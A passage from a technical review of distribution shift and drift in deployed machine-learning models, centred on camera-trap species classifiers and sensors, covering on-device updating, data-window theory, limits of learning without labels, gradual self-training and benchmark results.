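# Distribution shift after deployment, and keeping a model reliable by selecting data and updating on the device

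## What drift is and how a device can update its own model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that keeps changing over time. Both can affect camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave at one spot for months to photograph passing animals. Some of these cameras now run a species classifier on board, a model that takes a photograph and returns a species name. Before release, developers train the classifier on photographs to which people have attached the correct answer, called the label. Training sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an image into a prediction. Ecologists then install the camera in a place where none of the training photographs were taken. The trees and terrain are different, and over time grass grows up in front of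 the lens, the light changes with the season, and a migrating herd replaces the resident animals.

Rastikerdar and Guan (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps*, measured what this does to a classifier small enough for such a device. They trained it on images from 154 camera sites in the Serengeti. Its accuracy was 78.8% on new images from those sites, but 66.4%, 19.3% and 66.3% at three sites outside the training set. This is spatial shift, change from one deployment site to another. They then added the earliest images from each of the three sites to the training data and tested the model on the remaining images from the site's first third and on those from its last third. Between the two, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 52.1% at the first site, from 67.9% to 59.2% at the second and from 87.9% to 63.8% at the third. This is temporal shift, change over time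 at one site. The losses range from 9 to 60 points across only three sites, so the problem can be severe, but these results give little indication of how severe it usually is.

A fixed model keeps the same parameters after deployment, so any ability to withstand shift, called built-in robustness, must come from its training. In on-device updating, the device that runs the model also changes its parameters, using data it collected itself. Whether updating recovers the lost accuracy depends a good deal on which part of the data has changed.

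### Which part of the data changes

Let x stand for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its correct answer, such as the species. Their joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing, and it comes apart in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input.

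New vegetation changes p(x). The images look different, but a hyena in front of a bush is still a hyena. A migration changes p(y), the class frequencies. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of change for 546 camera traps. It divides each camera's record into 30-day intervals (longer where images were few), adds up the absolute changes in every species' share of the images from one interval to the next, and averages these totals over the record. A score of 0 means the mix never changes, and 2 means it is completely replaced each time. Two example cameras score 0.77 and 0.12. Half the score is the share of images that would have to change species, on average, to turn one interval's mix into the next, which is about 39% for the first camera and 6% for the second.

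A change in p(y|x) means that the same input now has a different correct answer. This is rare with photographs of animals but common with sensors. As a pressure sensor ages or warms up, the same raw reading corresponds to a different true pressure, so a calibration model that was accurate in spring can be wrong by autumn even though its inputs look the same.

The three are not independent. Suppose a lynx and a bobcat are equally likely to produce a particular blurred night image. If nine in ten cats in the area are bobcats, the answer "bobcat" is right nine times in ten. If the population shifts until nine in ten are lynx, the same answer is right one time in ten, although neither species looks any different. The change in p(y) has also changed p(y|x), at least for ambiguous inputs.

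*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y|x) real drift. It also classifies drift over time as abrupt (someone knocks the camera sideways), incremental (the grass grows), gradual (samples from the old and new distributions alternate for a while) or recurring (the seasons change). *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable changes as drift, so it treats a cycle of hot summers and cool winters as part of what the model should learn. That seems right for a model trained on several full years of data, but for a model deployed in July with no winter images in its training data, January is a shift even if it was predictable.

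A device in the field collects many inputs x but rarely their labels y, so it matters which changes can be detected from x alone. A change in p(x) is visible in x by definition. A change in p(y) can show up indirectly, because more wildebeest means more images that look like wildebeest, but only to the extent that the classes look different from one another. A change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) the same can't be detected from x. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states formally that a detector without labels can catch only changes in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) changes too.

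In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses unlabelled inputs to raise alarms about classifiers of tabular data. On ten datasets, they swapped the class labels around and left the inputs untouched. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, the detector's score for telling shifted batches from ordinary ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) stayed within 0.03 of its score with no shift. On the tenth, it picked up a slight disturbance that sampling had caused in the inputs. When they changed the class frequencies instead, the detector scored 0.92 or more on seven datasets, even though those changes barely hurt accuracy. Swapping labels is harsher than anything an ageing sensor does, but an alarm based only on inputs can still miss a large drop in accuracy or go off when accuracy has barely changed.

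### Three regimes

The kind of change also determines what a device should do with its old knowledge. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, organise their survey of on-device learning around this point. They cover about 70 works on TinyML, which is machine learning on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside sensors and wearables. They searched Google Scholar and then three other databases, followed up references, and kept works in which the learning runs, or could run, on the chip. They limit the hardware to memory on the order of a megabyte, a clock below 500 MHz and power below 500 milliwatts, which mostly excludes phones and the more powerful single-board computers.

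In the single-change regime, the distribution changes once, at deployment, and then stays the same. For example, someone buys a voice-controlled device and records their own wake word, after which the device needs no further learning. In the concept drift regime, the distribution changes repeatedly and old knowledge becomes outdated, as with the pressure sensor, so the learner should adapt fast and discard or give less weight to what it learned before. In the continual learning regime, the distribution also changes repeatedly, but each change adds something new to learn and the old knowledge remains relevant. Pavan and colleagues' example is a brain–machine interface that learns new motor commands from a wearer's brain signals and must keep recognising the earlier ones.

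The last two have the same formal definition: at some time after deployment, p(x, y) differs from what it was a step earlier. They differ in whether past data is assumed to be still useful, which is the designer's choice rather than a property of the data. Neither assumption fits a camera trap well. Last month's undergrowth is obsolete, which is a reason to forget it, but snow will return next winter, and a species absent since spring may return with it.

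Pavan and colleagues leave out the case without drift. There, collecting more labelled data and retraining offline would give the same gain more reliably, so updating on the device is justified only when there is drift.

### The parts of an on-device learner

Nearly every on-device learner has the same parts, and an image from the camera passes through them in order.

A feature extractor first turns the raw input into a much shorter list of numbers. For images and sound, it is usually a neural network that developers trained in advance and then froze. Calibration models for simple sensors often omit it, since an input such as a pressure reading is already short.

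Next, the device applies an admission rule to determine whether to keep the example. Data selection consists of this step and the choice of which stored examples to learn from. Most of the systems in the survey that learn once and then stop keep every example until the store is full. A few keep only the examples they rate as most informative.

The buffer is the store of examples that a learner keeps. In the single-change and concept drift regimes, many learners that update repeatedly have a buffer of one example, which they learn from when it arrives and then discard. This saves memory, but the learner sees each example only once and so needs more labelled ones. Memory limits, which Pavan and colleagues analyse part by part, explain much of the use of such small buffers.

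A trigger is the condition that starts an update. The most common is a full buffer. Others are a date, an alarm from a drift detector or, in one brain–machine interface, a fall in accuracy below a set threshold. An accuracy trigger requires the device to measure its own accuracy, which a camera in a forest can't do.

The update rule changes the model. It may run backpropagation, the standard training procedure that works out how each parameter contributed to the error, usually through the last layers only. Or it may do something much cheaper. A prototype classifier stores one average feature vector m for each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. To learn from a labelled example with features z, when the class already has n examples, it sets

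m ← m + (z − m) / (n + 1).

The step size, 1/(n + 1), shrinks as the number of examples n grows. After a thousand examples, a new one hardly moves the average, which suits continual learning but is too slow for fast drift. Replacing 1/(n + 1) with a constant lets recent examples dominate the average, but the old ones lose their influence.

Finally, the device starts using the updated model. Someone would test a centrally developed model first, but this one does not exist until the device has made it, and the device rarely has labelled data to spare for a test.

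### Labels, pseudo-labels and forgetting

Labels are scarce in the field because the interesting events are rare and identifying them takes expertise. At the cameras Jeon and colleagues studied, the two most common species make up about 71% of the images on average. Together they have roughly 4,500 images, while the two rarest have about 49. Fixed cameras do collect many images of the empty background, which take no effort to label and closely track the seasons.

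A device can work around the shortage of labels by using pseudo-labels, which means training on the model's own predictions as if they were correct. This can work while the model is mostly right. Rastikerdar and Guan point out that it fails when it is most needed, because a shift that makes the model less accurate also makes its pseudo-labels less accurate. At their worst site, where accuracy was 19.3%, about four in five pseudo-labels would have been wrong, and training on them would have reinforced the model's mistakes. Test-time adaptation, the broader family of methods, updates a model in use from unlabelled inputs alone, without its original training data. Some of these methods use pseudo-labels, and others adjust the model's internal statistics to the new inputs.

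Pavan and colleagues find four other ways to deal with the need for labels in systems built for real applications. A user can label a handful of examples. A second sensor can provide the labels, as when a drone's flight controller supplies the training signal for its camera. Some tasks need no labels; a fan monitor, for example, only has to learn what normal running looks like. Finally, a set-up procedure can ask the wearer to make known gestures in a known order, so the labels are fixed in advance. None of these methods transfers easily to a camera that records wild animals.

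An update can make a model worse even when its labels are correct. If the camera updates on a month of snow in which only hares and foxes appear, the model gets better at recognising hares and foxes in snow but may lose its ability to recognise badgers. Losing earlier abilities by training only on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, in which the device keeps some older examples and mixes them into each update, so that a January update still includes badgers from June. Replay takes up space in the buffer, and it is useful only if the older examples are still worth learning from. Continual learning generally assumes they are, whereas under concept drift they may be out of date.

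### What an operator can do

An operator facing drift has roughly four courses, and they combine.

The simplest approach is to use a robust model and never update it. In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) run Google's general wildlife classifier unchanged on camera images of feral cats and pigs from Queensland. This avoids the risk of a bad update and the work of labeling data. The model's accuracy can still fall as conditions drift, however, and larger models, which generally withstand shift better, may be too large for a battery-powered camera to run.

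The second option is to update the model on the device. The textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* lists the reasons for doing so: the raw data stay private, the device can adapt without a connection, and the model can fit one user or one place. But every device ends up with a different model, and there is no central place to measure how well each one works.

Engineers can instead update the model from a server, where they retrain it with ample computing power and varied data, test the result and send it out to devices. The data must first reach the server, which for remote cameras can mean collecting memory cards by hand. Rastikerdar and Guan cite an estimate of $2.15 million for field visits and data retrieval in a typical monitoring programme.

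The last option is to ask a person for labels, which can be used for either kind of update or just to correct the output. The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. In *Which camera-trap images to review?*, Tabak (2026) simulated partial reviews of four fully labelled surveys to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. Without review, the SpeciesNet classifier missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope. When a reviewer looked at two events per camera and then confirmed the classifier's most confident suggestion for each species, site and week, reviewing 15 to 27% of the images was enough to bring the average error to 0.04 or less. Reviewing the least certain images first, a standard way to choose what to label, did little better than choosing at random.

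Doing nothing is often a good choice. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare four options for a credit-risk model and assign each a cost: do nothing (0), recalibrate (1), retrain (5), or do both (6). Recalibrating corrects the stated probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers. On 1.35 million loans, a policy that acted only when drift and measured errors crossed set thresholds cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss in ranking quality. They chose the cost values themselves and picked the thresholds using the same years on which they scored the policy, which probably makes its results look better than they should. The policy also needs measured errors, which are available for loans because borrowers eventually repay or default. Jeon and colleagues study the same decision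 for cameras, which they call adapt-or-skip. Updating is right only if the updated model would perform better than the current one on the next interval, and the operator must decide before that interval begins.

### Testing in time order

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the data and hold some back. With a year of images from one camera, this puts photographs from the same week, and perhaps of the same animal, on both sides of the split. The score then answers a question no deployed device faces. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives this fault the name temporal bias: the training data include samples from after the test samples. The size of the effect can be large. In *SEROA* (2026), three classifiers of encrypted internet traffic all scored above 90% on a random split and about 75% on a split by date. (The measure was Macro-F1, which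 averages over classes a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.)

Streaming evaluation trains and tests a model in time order. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the model learns from labelled images up to interval j and is tested on unseen images from interval j + 1. The labelled images from interval j + 1 then join the training data, and the process repeats. Accuracy is averaged over species so that good results on common animals don't hide failure on rare ones. At a site with ten species, a classifier that recognises only the two most common scores 20%, even if those two fill 71% of the frames. This is a fair test of on-device updating because the model learns only from images a device could have collected by that point. It is still generous, because Jeon and colleagues give the model every past image with a correct label and no limit on storage. Their set-up therefore measures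 the difficulty of drift without the added limits of a small device.

A score on the next interval does not reveal forgetting until the forgotten conditions return, so work on continual learning keeps a separate test set for each earlier condition and repeats the tests after every update. The results can also depend on the length of the interval. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) split one stream of network traffic into periods of 9, 30 and 44 days, kept the model and training budget the same, and found substantial changes in both forecasting error and forgetting across four learning methods. A ranking of methods at 30-day intervals may not hold for a camera that updates every night, or for one that an ecologist visits twice a year.

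## Theory: how much recent data to learn from, and what cannot be learned without labels

A device that updates its own model needs a rule for how far back its training data should go. Recent examples match present conditions better than older ones, but there are fewer of them. Learning theory gives a formula for balancing relevance against quantity when every example is correctly labeled, but several of its main results for unlabeled data are proofs that no method can succeed without further assumptions.

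### The best window when labels are available

Suppose a device trains on its w most recent labelled examples, which form its window. Its excess error is the gap between its error rate and that of the best model of the same kind for present conditions. Up to constant factors, which are set to 1 here, theory bounds it by

excess error ≈ √(d/w) + D·w.

The term √(d/w) is the sampling error, where w is the number of examples. A small sample contains chance patterns, and a flexible model will fit them. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier that separates two classes using 99 features, d is 100. Quadrupling w halves the sampling error.

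The term D·w is the drift error, where D is the most that any candidate model's error rate can change from one example to the next. Over w examples these changes can add up to D·w, so a model that did well on the oldest data may now have an error rate higher by that much.

Lengthening the window shrinks the sampling error and raises the drift error. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

−½·√d·w^(−3/2) + D = 0, which gives w* = (√d / (2D))^(2/3).

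At that point the sampling error is exactly twice the drift error, and the total is about 1.9·(d·D)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the best achievable error only roughly doubles when drift is ten times faster.

| Model complexity d | Drift per example D | Best window w* | Error at w* | Best error with room for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 6,300 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1,360 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
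| 10 | 0.00001 | 2,900 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 630 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A small memory therefore increases error a lot when drift is slow but hardly at all when it is fast, because under fast drift the extra examples would be stale anyway. The lower rows show that adjusting a simpler model is a cheaper remedy than adding memory. At slow drift, a device with 1,000 examples cuts its excess error from 0.33 to 0.11 if it adjusts a model a tenth as complex, for instance by retraining only a small last layer. However, excess error is measured relative to the best model of the same kind, and the best simple model may be poor.

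D is drift per example, not per day. At a site where error rates can change by 0.001 a day, a device that gets 100 labelled examples a day has D = 0.00001 and a best window of 63 days. A device there that gets ten a day has D = 0.0001, a best window of about 136 days, and twice the error. The same environment therefore counts as slow or fast drift depending on how quickly labels arrive, and a camera with few labels will usually run short of labels before memory.

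### What the formula assumes

These numbers are proportions, not forecasts, because the true constants are unknown and the bound describes the worst sequence of changes that D allows. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces the trade-off to work in the 1990s by Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and others, which also established that no algorithm can guarantee better than the cube-root error in the worst case. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a fast algorithm with the same cube-root dependence on drift for linear classifiers whose training labels are sometimes wrong.

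The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but camera traps take photos in bursts, so a thousand frames may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. It assumes that the device learns from the window alone, whereas a real device usually starts from a pretrained model and needs fewer examples. Finally, it assumes that drift accumulates, so older data is always less relevant.

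A subtler problem is that D counts every change in any model's error rate, including changes that don't affect which model is best. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyzes this problem for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the relation between input and answer stays the same and only the random noise in the answers grows. Every model's error rises by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The right choice is to keep all the old data, but the usual drift term grows with the noise, which favors discarding it. The usual term also overestimates the effect of small shifts in the best model. If the best weights shift by a tenth of a unit, the extra squared error is on the order of a hundredth, but the standard bound adds on the order of a tenth.

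If only the input distribution p(x) changes and the model can represent the true rule, the best model stays the same and old data stay useful. A small classifier on a microcontroller often can't represent the true rule everywhere, so its best fit changes when the inputs do.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

A device doesn't know the value of D. Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure doesn't need it and never estimates the drift. It starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the current window of the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If the two sets look alike, it continues, because a longer window lowers the sampling error and adds little error from drift. If they differ by more than sampling noise could explain, it stops and returns r.

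For two-class problems, the device makes the comparison by taking the latest 2r labelled examples, flipping the labels on the newer half, and training a model on the mixture. If nothing has changed, the flipped labels contradict the others, and no model can get an error rate much below one half. If the relation between inputs and answers has changed, a model can fit part of both halves. The measured difference is one half minus the best error rate on the mixture.

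The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, and Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Sometimes their doubling method does much better than the formula. In one of their constructions, the labels in two tiny regions flip back and forth at every step, so each step changes the distribution by D, but every past distribution stays within D of the current one. With D = 0.001, the formula keeps on the order of 100 examples and guarantees an error near 0.1. The doubling method keeps the whole history, and its error approaches 0.001.

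The guarantee is less useful on small devices. The difference between the two sets can never exceed one half, because the longer window contains the shorter one, while the stopping threshold is at least 4·√(d/r). With d = 100 and constants again set to 1, the threshold stays above one half until r reaches 6,400. On a device with 1,000 examples, the method would therefore never detect a shift and would return the largest window that fits. It also has to solve the flipped-label problem at every doubling, and solving it exactly is intractable for many kinds of model.

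*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each candidate model's current loss without an explicit window. It treats the model's past losses as a noisy signal over time, and a wavelet transform rewrites that signal as differences between neighbouring stretches at many time scales. The method shrinks all the differences, sets the small ones, which are probably noise, to zero, and estimates the current loss from what remains. Training then needs one run instead of a number that grows with the logarithm of the history's length, but the error bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

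The wavelet method's test results are mixed. On a smooth synthetic signal with known, low noise, the window method had a mean squared error of 0.51, against 0.07 for the simplest wavelets and 0.007 for smoother ones. On a signal that jumped between two values, with the noise level unknown, the window method was sometimes slightly better. Another test used 192 months of Dubai apartment sales to choose each month among ten price models trained on different lengths of history. With 1% of the data held out for checking models, the simplest wavelets had an error of 0.072, against 0.079 for a window-based alternative. With 5% held out, the alternative had the lower error, 0.072 against 0.074. So the gain appears when data for checking are scarce, as they normally are on a device, though training ten models a month is work for a server.

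In federated learning, a server builds one shared model from data on many devices. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate window of recent data for each device. Other things being equal, a device whose surroundings change four times as fast should keep a history half as long. The benefit of separate windows is clearest when one device is changing and another is stable, because a shared window short enough for the changing device throws away good data from the stable one. If the stable device's data are seven times as uncertain as the changing device's, the error bound with a shared window is twice the bound with separate windows.

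In an experiment on temperature distributions, separate windows cut the excess error in December by 52% compared with a tuned shared window. The gain shrank when the devices drifted at similar speeds, and Dorn and colleagues do not claim that separate windows always help. Their rule for choosing windows when drift rates are unknown needs a separate stream of validation data, and their analysis does not account for storage or computation.

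### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

All of these methods need correct labels. Without them a more basic obstacle appears, and a pressure sensor is enough to show it.

Suppose a classifier labels raw pressure readings "normal" or "alarm". In the training data the readings ran from 0 to 50, and those above 40 meant alarm. Some months after installation, every reading falls between 60 and 70. In world A the pressure has risen, and every reading means alarm. In world B the sensor has aged and reads 35 units too high, so the true pressure is between 25 and 35 and every reading means normal. The two worlds have the same training data and the same p(x), and differ only in p(y|x), so the device computes the same thing in both. If it answers "alarm" for a share q of readings, its error rate is 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so the error rate is at least one half in at least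 one of the worlds. More unlabeled readings would not help. An engineer who knows how such sensors age could make a reasonable guess, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the problem can remain even under assumptions that seem to rule it out. One common assumption is covariate shift, meaning that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use. It holds trivially in both of the sensor's worlds, because no training reading fell between 60 and 70. Two other common assumptions are that the inputs in training and use are similarly distributed, and that some single model of the chosen kind does well on both. Even when covariate shift is combined with either of these, for any learning method and any amount of data there is a task on which, at least half the time, the method ends up with an error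 rate of one half or worse.

In the construction for similar inputs, the training inputs are the odd-numbered points on a line, all with the answer 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so the two sets look alike. But the answers at the even-numbered points could all be 0 or all be 1.

If the old and new inputs are similar and a single model can perform well on both distributions, learning without new labels can succeed even when the covariate shift assumption fails. But under those conditions, training on the original labelled data and ignoring the new inputs already works. These assumptions therefore support building robustness into a fixed model as much as they support adaptation.

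Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a natural form of data selection, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. This cuts the error from 100% to 0 in one of their tasks, but raises it from 0 to 100% in another. The two tasks have the same training data and the same new inputs but opposite correct answers after deployment, so the device cannot determine from its data which task it faces.

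Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, unlabelled data from the new conditions provably help, because they can make up most of those examples.

A device could use an estimate of its model's accuracy to decide when to ask for help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that estimating accuracy under shift without labels is no easier than finding the best predictor. Unless the model is restricted in some way, its accuracy can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift fully determine p(y|x), and p(y|x) is enough to derive the best predictor.

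Estimates of a model's accuracy on unlabelled data depend on what we assume has changed. Suppose 90% of lynx photographs show clear ear tufts, and 40% of bobcat photographs seem to. A model that answers "lynx" when it finds tufts is right 75% of the time on training data with equal numbers of each cat. After deployment, 85% of the unlabelled images show tufts. If each cat shows tufts as often as before and only the proportions of the two cats have changed, 90% of the images must be lynx, and accuracy has risen to 87%. If instead an image with or without tufts is as likely to be a lynx as it was in training, so that p(y|x) is unchanged, accuracy has fallen to 72%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so they can't show which assumption is correct. Garg and colleagues give a general version of this example, in which any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the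 other.

They also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy without labels. They use labelled data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. In use, the share of unlabelled examples above that threshold is the estimated accuracy. Across image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The estimate could be used to trigger updates, but their theorem shows that it must fail on some shifts. A likely example is an aged sensor paired with a confident classifier.

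### Following a gradual shift with pseudo-labels

The impossibility results concern a single jump from training conditions to new ones, but a device in the field often sees the conditions in between. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, asked whether data from these intermediate conditions helps self-training, in which a model learns only from its own pseudo-labels. In the gradual version, the model labels a batch of slightly shifted data, retrains on those labels, and repeats this with the next batch.

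To see why this can work, consider two clouds of points with a boundary in the middle of the gap between them. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. If every point moves by less than the margin, the old boundary still puts every point on the correct side, so the pseudo-labels are all correct and retraining on them moves the boundary back to the middle of the gap. After a larger move, the old boundary may put some points on the wrong side. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a perfect classifier gets everything wrong two steps later, and still does after self-training on the final data alone.

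They tested this on synthetic data, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1973, where the task was to classify gender. These are the accuracies on the final, most shifted data:

| Method | Synthetic | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
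| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The gain is large on the digits but modest on the portraits, the only one of the three datasets with a real shift. The model scored 98% on portraits from the period it was trained on, and gradual self-training recovers less than half of the accuracy the model lost on portraits from other periods.

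The proof assumes that at every step some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin, that no point in either class moves as far as the margin between steps, and that the class frequencies stay constant. Retraining must also use regularisation, which limits how extreme the model can become, and hard pseudo-labels, which give one answer rather than a probability. Otherwise the existing model already fits its own labels perfectly, so retraining does not change it. In a second set of runs on the digits, accuracy was 84% with both regularisation and hard labels, 46% without regularisation and 44% with soft labels.

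Even under these assumptions, the guarantee weakens with each step. If s is the shift per step as a fraction of the margin, each step multiplies the bound on the model's loss by 2/(1 − s) and adds a smaller amount for limited data. That factor is at least 2, and it is 4 when the shift is half the margin. At a factor of 2, a loss of 1% could pass 50% after six steps. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which the loss does grow exponentially, so the bound is not just pessimistic. But they also prove that the model tracks the shift with no loss when each class is a round Gaussian cloud and unlabelled data are unlimited. Even with no shift, one round of self-training can double the loss, and over many rounds the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

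*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) proves an error bound for self-training that grows linearly with the number of steps. The bound applies to smoother loss functions and does not require hard pseudo-labels. It explains why, in the paper's experiments on four datasets, the final error first fell and then rose as the same shift was split into more steps. However, the bound does not show that self-training beats a fixed model, because the lemma behind it also gives a bound with a term of the same form for a model that never changes.

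*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) says that exponential growth in error is conjectured to be unavoidable for some families of problems, and identifies conditions under which the error stays bounded. Practical methods have improved. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) changes how self-training moves the model between stages, to make the transition more stable. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits, although its data splits may differ from those of Kumar and colleagues.

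### Predictions for a device, and where real drift departs from them

When labels are available, the window formula also shows when updating is worthwhile. A fixed model that fits its site perfectly on the first day has an excess error of at most D·t after t examples. With d = 100 and D = 0.00001, it has lower error than the best-window learner for about 19,000 examples, and lower error than a learner that can store only 1,000 examples for about 33,000. At D = 0.0001, it does better than the best-window learner for only about 4,000 examples. If installation at a new site has already added 0.2 to the fixed model's error, the best-window learner does better from the start at the slower drift rate. A feature extractor that ignores undergrowth and lighting lowers D for both kinds of model, so robustness from training also makes updating less work.

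Theory predicts that adapting without labels will work less well at installation than afterwards. Moving from the training sites to a new one is a single jump with no intermediate data, and the model may produce too few correct pseudo-labels to learn from, as at Rastikerdar and Guan's worst camera site. Adaptation is more likely to work when the model starts out accurate and conditions then change slowly. Even then, the model should be updated only as often as needed to keep each shift within the margin, which favours triggering updates by the amount of drift over a nightly schedule.

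Kumar and colleagues call a shift gradual when each image changes a little at a time, as when grass grows, but not when only the proportions of different images change. In one experiment they replaced upright digits with fully rotated ones at 5% per step. Each batch resembled the last, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting in a single jump. Proportions also change when snow covers a few more camera sites in a valley each week, or when one species slowly displaces another. The second case also breaks the assumption that class frequencies stay constant. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a label-free method with aggressive update settings collapsed in four of eight runs when the class mix changed over time.

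The window formula fails when seasons recur. Last January's images may be more useful this January than September's, but a continuous window can't include them without also including September's. The doubling procedure would stop at the change of season, before reaching last winter's snow images. A replay buffer that keeps a few examples of each condition can hold data that any recency rule would discard.

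*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that, when the data changes suddenly, a window that starts after the break has no drift error, and one that includes the break has drift error in proportion to its share of old data. Suppose someone knocked a camera sideways 400 labelled images ago and its buffer holds 1,000, so 60% of the buffer is out of date. With d = 100, discarding the old images leaves a sampling error of 0.5. Keeping them gives an error of 0.32 plus 0.6 times the size of the break, measured as the largest change in any model's error rate. Keeping them is therefore better unless the break exceeds about 0.3, so a device that empties its buffer at every drift alarm will often do worse than one that ignores the alarm.

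## Fixed models tested on later data and new sites

The window formula bounds how fast a fixed model's error can grow, but measuring the actual rate requires data with recorded dates and places. Researchers long studied artificial shifts, such as recoloured handwritten digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead contains ten datasets with natural shifts, such as those between hospitals, countries, online shoppers and camera traps.

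The camera-trap set has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several parts of the world, with 182 labels, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from 243 of the cameras. They tested it on photographs those cameras took on other days and on photographs from 48 cameras not used in training. Macro F1, which counts every species equally, was 47.0 at the seen cameras and 31.0 at the unseen ones. Accuracy, which depends mostly on empty frames and common animals, fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

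Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods designed to resist shift. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training images and ignores which camera took them. CORAL adds a penalty when the features of images from different cameras have different averages or covariances. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when the best final classifier for one camera's features differs from the best for another's. Group DRO concentrates on whichever camera currently has the highest error. At the unseen cameras, CORAL scored 32.8, IRM 15.1 and Group DRO 23.9, against 31.0 for ordinary training. CORAL's gain is close to the normal variation between training runs, and at the seen cameras it scored 3.5 points lower than ordinary training.

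A likely reason is that cameras differ in their animals as well as their backgrounds. If one camera mostly photographs impala and another mostly turkeys, a penalty that makes features match across the two cameras also makes the features of impala and turkeys more alike. Across the benchmark, the methods clearly helped on only one dataset, of toxic online comments. On that dataset, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to 70%, but every group in the test had appeared in the training data.

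Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS on which models' performance dropped a lot, so these drops are not typical. They examined but left out other datasets because the shift did little harm, including road scenes from different locations and product reviews from different years.

Newer and much broader classifiers still lose accuracy at new sites. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) tested SpeciesNet, which has more than 2,000 labels, on images from ten camera locations in the Serengeti and ten in Nkhotakota, a wildlife reserve in Malawi. SpeciesNet's training data include the Serengeti sites but not the Nkhotakota ones. Its accuracy was 93.7% in the Serengeti and 69.2% in Nkhotakota, although it has a label for every species in the test. On species outside each region's ten most frequent, accuracy was 84.2% in the Serengeti and 44.0% in Nkhotakota.

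Part of that gap may have other causes. If the Serengeti test photographs were in the training data, 93.7% is too high. The Nkhotakota images could also be harder, but GPT-5, a general OpenAI model that can name animals in photographs, dropped only two points, from 87.4% on the Serengeti set to 85.4% on the Nkhotakota set. If that drop measures the difference in difficulty, harder images explain about a twelfth of SpeciesNet's loss. BioCLIP 2, the large biological image model that Jeon and colleagues ran at their 546 cameras, was less accurate at both places, scoring 72.7% on the Serengeti set and 64.4% on the Nkhotakota set.

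### Splitting a record at a date

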